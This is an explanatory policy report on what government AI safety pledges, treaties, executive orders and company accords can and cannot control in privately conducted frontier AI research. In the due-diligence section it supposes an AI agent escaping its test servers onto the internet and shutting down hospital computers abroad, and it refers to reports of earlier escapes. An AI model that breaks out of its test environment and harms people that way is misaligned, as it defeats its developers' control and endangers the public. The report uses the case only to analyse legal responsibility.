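# What Government AI Safety Commitments Can and Cannot Control in Privately Conducted Research

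## What have governments promised, and who runs the experiments?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Since 2023 governments have made promises about it in summit declarations, executive orders, laws and agreements with companies. A government safety commitment is any such promise, whatever its legal form. US government documents issued since September 2026 use the term "super intelligence" for AI, so promises on the same subject now appear under two names.

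Most of the experiments these promises concern take place outside government. Privately conducted research includes experiments by companies, charities or individuals, and some of it receives public money. In AI, governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies build. Individual laws define these models more exactly, by computing power, revenue or tested ability. Governments face a similar problem in biology with gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission, and they faced it earlier in cryptography and nuclear physics.

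A government can sign an AI safety commitment without running, funding or even knowing about a particular experiment. How much the commitment can control that experiment depends on the kind of commitment and on when the government intervenes.

### Five kinds of commitment

- A declaration is a political text in which governments make promises to each other. It has no legal force, and companies are not parties to it. Talks between two governments, such as the US-China dialogue on AI, can end in a text of the same sort.
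- A treaty is also a promise between states, but international law makes it binding. The duty falls on the state. As a rule a laboratory notices a treaty only after the national legislature has passed a law to carry it out, which is how the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 reaches private biologists.
- An executive order is an instruction from a head of government to the government's own agencies. It can change what they buy, fund, test or enforce, but it cannot give them powers that the legislature has withheld, and a successor can withdraw it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, mentions a recent case, the order of December 2025 against AI regulation by US states.
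- A voluntary accord is a set of promises that companies make to or with a government and that no statute requires. The White House accord of September 2026 belongs here. So do the agreements under which, by Hatheway's account, a federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The state commits itself to enforcing a rule, and the company has to obey it or face a penalty. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a well-known example.

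Only the statute directly puts a duty on a private laboratory. An executive order can do so indirectly, by directing an agency to use any power it already has over the company. The other three depend on a further step, either a national law or the company's consent.

News reports tend to call all five "commitments", and the texts themselves overlap. At the second AI summit, for instance, a declaration mentioned an accord with companies without making the accord more binding.

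### The summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union resolved to identify shared risks from frontier AI and to build "respective risk-based policies," which they accepted might differ from country to country. Of the four summit texts, this one covers private research in the most detail. The signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The signatories also made greater transparency by private developers part of their own agenda, but did not specify how a government should obtain it from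 an unwilling company.

At a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported the creation of AI safety institutes and promised to cooperate on safety research. They also recognised that companies have a "particular responsibility" and "note[d]" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a list of promises by AI developers. "Note" is about the weakest verb in diplomatic drafting, because it only acknowledges that something exists.

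The Paris statement of February 2025, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), sets out different priorities, such as wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, jobs and energy use. Its signatories agreed to work on a public-interest AI platform and on observatories for the job market. They wrote almost nothing about private research, except to note the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and say that work on transparency would continue. Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to *AI Summit 2025* (Down To Earth, 2025). The American absence matters more for private research because so many frontier developers are American companies.

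Both countries joined the endorsers again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) gave 88 countries and organisations, and the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) gave 91. The endorsers called for cheaper access to AI, more training for workers and better research infrastructure. On private developers, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety", although it has a passage on secure and trusted AI.

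Between 2023 and 2026 the list of signatories roughly tripled while the passages on private developers shrank. A shift of interest from catastrophic risk towards access and growth was probably a bigger reason than the difficulty of getting 89 parties to agree, since the Seoul group had only 11 members and its text went no further than Bletchley's on private developers. All four texts set agendas for governments, but none names an experiment that a signatory must forbid or provides a penalty.

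### How much of the research is private

The private share of AI research is large on every common measure, though the figures need some care.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, has the best count of finished models. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Another five came from collaborations between industry and academia, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The underlying data come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. The list therefore does not cover all AI research, and it leaves out a university group that publishes a useful method without a prominent model. The United States had 50 of the models and China 30, so two governments have most of the leading developers on their territory.

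Computing power is harder to measure. Hatheway writes that nearly 80 percent of it is in private hands, and gives no source. The figure matches Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, which found that companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that *GPU Clusters*, the dataset behind the study, covers only 10–20% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, a caveat the commentary leaves out. They believe the sample is broadly representative, but the 80% is companies' share of that sample.

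A newer estimate, based on chip ownership, comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. It reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The private sector's total share must be higher, since this figure covers only five companies. Ownership is a poor guide to who runs frontier experiments, though, because the top laboratories do not use most of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports this, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining computing power faster than the industry as a whole.

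Hatheway's claim that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector also needs correcting. Stanford HAI's education chapter reports 65% for the United States and Canada in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. A chart in the same chapter shows 62.75%, which is consistent with the 65% if the higher figure leaves out graduates who are self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. The share going to universities has nearly doubled since 2022, so the common claim that academia is losing graduates ever faster is out of date. About 2% of the graduates went into government, which has to find people among them who can judge what companies tell it.

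AI is an extreme case of a wider pattern in which business accounts for most research and development spending. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the business share was 73% in 2024, up from 67% in 2010, according to the OECD (2026). In the European Union it was 66.5%, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU research spending reaches record €403 billion, Belgium sees significant increase*. For the United States, *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science, estimates that business paid for $592 billion (75%) of the $792 billion spent in 2024, and the federal government for $148 billion (19%), all in 2017 dollars. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to another NCSES count.

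These totals don't show what kind of research is funded or where public money goes, and both matter for control. Most business money goes into development, and the federal government is still the largest funder of basic research in the United States, with 40% against 34% for business, according to NCSES. Public money pays for 52% of research at US universities, according to AAU, an association of research universities. The NCSES tables show that businesses received 59% of federal research money in 1963 and 19% in 2024. The 2024 amount was about $28 billion. Businesses performed 77% of all US research that year, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, so federal money covered only about 5% of the work done inside companies.

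### The stages of an experiment

To develop a new frontier model, a company raises money, buys or rents chips, and trains the model. It then tests the model and uses it internally. It may publish some findings, and eventually it offers the model to customers. A government can intervene at any of these stages. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists proposals for several of them, including controls on inputs, licensing, and a temporary or permanent pause on development.

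When the government pays for research, it can attach a funding condition, which is a rule that the researcher or institution must follow in return. Based on the spending figures, these conditions will probably affect university laboratories more than companies. University laboratories often depend on grants, while a company that pays for its own training runs has no grant that the government could withdraw.

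Controlling inputs is more promising for AI than for most sciences, because a frontier model needs many specialised chips, and chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Computation can also be measured, so legislators can set a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 operations, above which a legal duty applies. However, chip controls also affect the many owners of computing power who build no frontier models.

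The government can also forbid the experiment, require a licence for it, or allow it only with certain precautions. This is the most direct form of control and the most demanding for the government, which has to know about the experiment in advance and be able to define in law what it wants to prevent. A training run for a dangerous model may look much like any other from outside the building.

The stage after training is internal deployment, when only the company that built the model uses it, for example to write code or run further AI research. A law about products may not apply yet because no customer has bought anything, and some laws also contain a research exemption, which excludes research and development from rules on products or uses. A model that can speed up the next round of research may have its largest effects at this stage, before anyone outside the company has seen it.

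Publication raises different problems, because a paper or code can count as speech. Lawyers use the term "prior restraint" for a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as a "deemed export". AI companies already withhold a good deal voluntarily. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. At this stage, a government may want more disclosure from a company as often as it wants less.

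Regulators know the release stage best because it resembles the sale of any other product. In May 2026 the White House was considering a federal review of new models before release, though Hatheway, citing the New York Times, adds that the review would not necessarily have blocked a release. How much a government can do after release depends on how the model is released. Companies offered 45 of the 95 models through an interface on their own servers, where they can change or withdraw the model later. Others released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, so a government that waits until release has very little control over such a model.

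## Does a country's pledge bind its scientists and firms?

A government's international pledge does not by itself legally bind the country's scientists or companies. International law treats a promise between states as a matter for those states, with narrow exceptions such as war crimes. A company could not be prosecuted for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, because doing so is not an offence.

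A political statement can occasionally bind the government that makes it. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that France was bound by public statements from its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court found that France had intended to commit itself. But France ran those tests itself, so its government could end them by ordering its armed forces to stop. A government making a similar promise about private AI experiments would still need legal power over the companies.

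Countries differ in how a treaty becomes law for companies at home. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes nobody's rights or duties without an act of Parliament. In the United States, some treaties work directly as law and others need an act of Congress. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court treated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as one that needs an act. The Court also read the act Congress had passed to implement it narrowly, and threw out the conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's doorknob and car. A national court can therefore limit a treaty's domestic effect even after the legislature has acted. The Dutch constitution gives direct force to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone. Safety treaties seldom contain such provisions, because a typical article places duties on states, beginning "Each State Party shall".

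Passing the domestic law that carries out a treaty can take years. The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Congress did not pass the criminal law implementing it until 1990.

### When a state answers for a private laboratory

A state may also have to answer to other states for harm that a laboratory on its territory causes abroad. Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles by a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, but international courts have since relied on many of them as customary law. They contain no safety rules. According to the commission's commentary, they cover the general conditions and consequences of responsibility, so the duty that a state has broken must come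 from elsewhere, such as a treaty or custom.

Suppose that a company in one country tests an AI agent on its own servers, and the agent gets onto the internet and shuts down hospital computers in another country. Under Article 2 the first country has committed a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Four of the rules on attribution could matter here:

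- Article 4 covers state organs, including regional governments. A ministry's own AI institute would count, but a private company would not, however large it was.
- Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. A firm that inspected other laboratories on a regulator's behalf might qualify. A company with a licence to run experiments has permission to act, which is different from public power.
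- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An experiment that a defence ministry ordered could meet this test, while public funding alone would not. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, yet it did not attribute their abuses in general to the United States, because it found no effective control over the operations in question.
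- Article 11 covers conduct that the state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The Court found in 1980 that Iran had done this with the students who occupied the US embassy in Tehran. A government that defended a leading AI company after an accident would probably not have gone that far.

The imaginary company fails all four tests unless the government was much more involved than governments usually are. But the government could still be responsible for its own conduct. During an earlier debate on the draft articles, a speaker at the International Law Commission pointed out that this could happen when state organs should have prevented or punished a private act and did not.

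### Due diligence

This second route depends on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm that private individuals and companies under its jurisdiction may cause abroad. The best-known example is a Canadian metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In decisions of 1938 and 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded the United States $78,000 and set operating rules for the smelter. The ruling affected a private company, but only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration and was willing to impose the result on the company. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, although the court never determined who had laid them.

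International courts have since explained what reasonable steps involve. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required governments to enforce their rules with some vigilance and to monitor private operators. A tribunal for seabed disputes advised in 2011 that the standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge grows. In July 2025, the ICJ applied similar reasoning to climate change, advising that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emissions.

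In the AI accident, whether the state was at fault would depend on what its government knew or should have known, and on what it then did. Due diligence is a duty of effort, so a state that required secure test environments and checked them would not be at fault merely because one failed. A state that had read the company's reports of earlier escapes and done nothing would have a weak defence. The hardest case is a government that never asked for such reports. It could plead ignorance, but the rulings on monitoring suggest that this is a poor excuse when an activity's dangers are well known.

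It is less certain whether the duty covers this kind of harm. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm apply to activities that cause it through their "physical consequences", which fits a leaking virus better than an AI agent. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on a norm, which it called voluntary, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving computer networks. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Many academic lawyers disagree, and no international court has ruled on the question for AI.

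Another weakness is that, under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A neighbour that thinks another country's laboratory rules are too loose may therefore have no claim until something goes wrong, unless that country has skipped a required step such as an environmental impact assessment.

After a breach, Article 31 requires the state to make full reparation for the injury, and under Article 32 it cannot use its own law, such as a constitutional protection for the experiment, as an excuse for failing to do so. Enforcing this is harder because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The injured state can respond with countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the other state, but a small country has few obligations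 whose suspension would hurt a large one. The laboratory itself owes nothing under these rules, so victims would have to sue it under national law.

### Treaties that oblige states to control private actors

Governments can close much of this gap by promising each other to control private conduct, as they have done for weapons and space. Three treaties and one UN Security Council resolution word this obligation quite differently.

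| Instrument | Operative words | What the state must do at home |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | Stop anyone under its jurisdiction or control from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons, by means it chooses |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | "prohibit natural and legal persons", "including enacting penal legislation" | Pass criminal laws for people and companies on its territory, extend them to its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority |
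| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | "authorization and continuing supervision" | Approve private space activities, supervise them and answer for them internationally |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), paragraph 2 | "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" | Forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves the most to the state. It has no inspectorate and does not list research among the activities it bans. The ban depends on purpose and covers only agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A company that makes a virus more transmissible to study vaccines can therefore stay outside the ban, although the experiment may be just as dangerous if the virus escapes.

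The Chemical Weapons Convention requires much more of chemical companies. Their governments must collect declarations about certain chemicals and let international inspectors into private plants. Research is a permitted purpose under this treaty too, as long as the types and amounts of chemicals are consistent with it.

The Outer Space Treaty goes furthest in making states responsible for private conduct. States "bear international responsibility" for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out, so an injured country does not need to prove that the state directed or controlled the company. Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles allows special rules of this kind. The treaty has led countries to pass licensing laws, such as the one under which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves private rocket launches.

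The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 after investigators exposed a network around the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology. The Council used powers that bind every UN member, including countries that had never joined the weapons treaties. The resolution also requires states to secure sensitive materials and control exports. A committee collects reports from governments but cannot write their laws, and countries still implement the resolution unevenly.

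All of these duties would already cover a company that used AI to develop a biological weapon, since the ban does not depend on the tool, but none covers a dangerous AI experiment as such. The weapons instruments define what nobody may make, and governments have no comparable definition for AI. The space treaty is probably the better model, because a state can license and supervise an activity without first listing forbidden experiments. However, supervision is easier for space because everyone can see a rocket launch. An AI counterpart to Resolution 1540 would in principle be the fastest route, but the United States and China can each veto it.

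### The Council of Europe convention

The main AI treaty is much less demanding about private actors. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on May 17, 2024, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. States that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

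For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) gives states a choice. They must "address risks and impacts" from private AI activities, but they can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or "by taking other appropriate measures". Each state must declare its choice and may change it later. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" in its declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Such measures must conform with the convention's object and purpose, but a government could try to meet its obligation with guidance or an industry code, which a duty to "prohibit and prevent" would not allow.

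Article 3(3) excludes most of the research this report covers, because it exempts "research and development activities regarding artificial intelligence systems not yet made available for use" from the convention. The exemption does not extend to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the convention would cover an undisclosed trial of a persuasive chatbot on real voters but not an ordinary training run. The article does not settle whether a model is "available for use" when only the company's own staff can use it, as in internal deployment. The provisions on supervised testing environments and international cooperation still apply to exempt research, but neither forbids anything.

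The treaty also lacks the five ratifications it needs, three of which must come from Council of Europe members. It takes effect about three months after the fifth. The European Union ratified on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe. In June the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no date for the convention's entry into force for the Union. The United States signed in 2024, but signing without ratifying obliges a state only to refrain from defeating a treaty's purpose. China has not signed. For European companies, the enforceable duties come from the EU AI Act, and would still do so if the convention never took effect.

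### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, have a set of understandings on AI safety but no treaty. The understandings came from two meetings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November.

The two governments' texts on the September meeting nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". Neither passage defines an incident,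 sets a time for reporting one, or mentions companies. The Associated Press, in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

By mid-November the channel was still not operational. Officials relied mostly on direct contact, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters. The exchange of testing practices was at an even earlier stage. In prepared remarks on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer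 communication on AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it mentions neither the exchange nor the channel.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but his wording in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* contains two different promises. One is that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The other is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would leave smaller ones open. No official text resolves the difference, because the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to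 use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a separate memorandum on military crisis communication, which China's foreign ministry had announced in September, was still unfinished in November.

Neither side agreed to limit AI development. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). But at the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported, and Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead in the race. These understandings don't require any company in either country to change an experiment. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would affect a developer mainly through the terms of a defence contract. Even the incident channel will depend on private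 firms, because a government can warn the other side only about incidents it has heard of, and the company will usually know first.

### Are promises without legal force worth making?

Supporters of non-binding pledges argue first that they are faster to agree. The Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature for more than two years, while the United States and China agreed on an incident channel at one summit. Officials can revise an informal arrangement as the technology changes, without waiting for parliaments. It can also include governments that would refuse a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two sides should be used to communicating before an emergency forces them to.

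A pledge can also help governments coordinate their use of powers they already have. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA reported that they promised in it to work together against theft and smuggling, and each can act on that promise through its existing criminal and customs laws. Shared expectations may also gradually define what due diligence requires. If most governments come to accept that developers should test powerful models before release, a court could treat a testing rule as one of the reasonable steps expected of a careful state. Governments weaken that argument each time they stress that such measures are voluntary, as they did in New Delhi.

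The nuclear industry provides evidence for both sides. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents whose radiation might cross a border. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not follow the guidelines and promptly warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout before any warning came. Yet negotiators were able to work from the guidelines, and governments adopted a binding convention on early notification only five months after the accident. That convention, too, places the duty to notify on states, and a private reactor operator's duty to report an accident comes from national law.

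## What have companies promised governments, and have they kept their word?

A government that has no law to apply can still ask companies for promises. The US government has relied heavily on such promises, starting with a set of commitments the White House obtained in July 2023.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight promises. They would attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and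 cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises covered only new models more powerful than existing ones. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

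Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not agreed on how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway, and still have done all the testing it promised.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how it would stay below them. If a company could not stay below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government. Because this promise covers development as well as deployment, it could stop a training run, which makes it the strongest promise about research that companies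 have made to any government. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate".

### Agreements to test models

A testing agreement gives the government access to the model itself. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

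The UK's AI Security Institute also began without statutory power to demand a model, but companies have given it a good deal of access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the institute's July 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the institute had turned off important cyber safeguards.

Governments have probably learned more about unreleased models from these agreements than from any declaration, but the agreements don't give testers control over what a company does with their findings. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company can disagree with a finding and release the model anyway. The public may not learn of the disagreement, because the early US agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the testing, according to the Congressional Research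 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that creates a larger voluntary review focused on cybersecurity. A May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the final order allows 30. PPC Land reports that Trump had delayed signing after industry objected.

Section 3(a) of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The label therefore depends only on tested cybersecurity ability,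 not on a compute threshold, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Under Section 3(b), a developer can then ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. The general public may get the model well after this limited release. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret.

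In section 3(c) of the order, the president ruled out reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This clause governs only how section 3 is interpreted and leaves every power under other laws intact, so it does not guarantee free research. The same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Section 5(c) also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not rely on section 3(c) alone to challenge a later licensing rule.

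In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It appears to leave out models whose developers publish the weights. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so reviewers would see little of the earlier experiments. The framework would also reportedly limit the developer's own employees' access to the model during the review. Such restrictions on internal deployment are rare, but this one would last at most 30 days and apply only to companies that volunteer.

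In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Secrecy is a problem for democracy, and it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies have kept their promises. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Ropes & Gray expects companies to face pressure to join, since voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become an expected standard, and a company that stays out may have to explain why.

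### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

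Unlike the August framework, this text is public. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
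- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole process and receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor.

The accord, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, applies the internal controls "during training and deployment", so they cover models that no customer has used. The 2023 commitments were narrower and concentrated on testing before release. But the companies did not repeat their Seoul promise to stop development when a risk is too high. A signatory could monitor a dangerous training run, have its auditor confirm that the monitoring works, and still continue the run.

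The accord has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, no government agency to supervise it and no penalties. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they were committed to the steps regardless.

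### When a public promise becomes enforceable

The accord has no penalties, but a company that breaks it could still face legal action. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses the possibility of action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies don't have to make promises about safety, but a company that makes a false one in public can be liable.

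The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It first needs an order that the company can violate. Its privacy case against Facebook followed this typical sequence. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users by promising to keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order about its future conduct. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

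The FTC would have a clear case against an AI company that told customers an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had. The accord might help the FTC, since the signatories wrote that these steps would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Most failures would be harder to prosecute. The accord calls for "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust. A broken promise is also not automatically deceptive. The FTC would need evidence that the promise was misleading when the company made it, or that the company kept advertising a practice it had abandoned. A company can usually avoid the second charge by announcing the change.

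The FTC has the least power over the most private research. If a company never sells a model, it is hard to argue that a false statement about the model's training influenced a purchase. The August framework raises a similar problem, because consumers cannot rely on terms they have not seen. The FTC also cannot accuse a company of breaking a commitment it never signed. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the agency choosing to bring a case, although state consumer laws offer other routes. The Cato Institute also worries about the opposite danger, that a government with no defined limits could use the accord to punish companies it dislikes.

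Signatories could also face private lawsuits after an accident. As with a state's due diligence, a court might judge a company's care against widely accepted controls, even if the company had not signed. Establishing that standard would take years of litigation, and the lawsuits would help only people who had already been harmed.

### What the compliance studies found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%.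 OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

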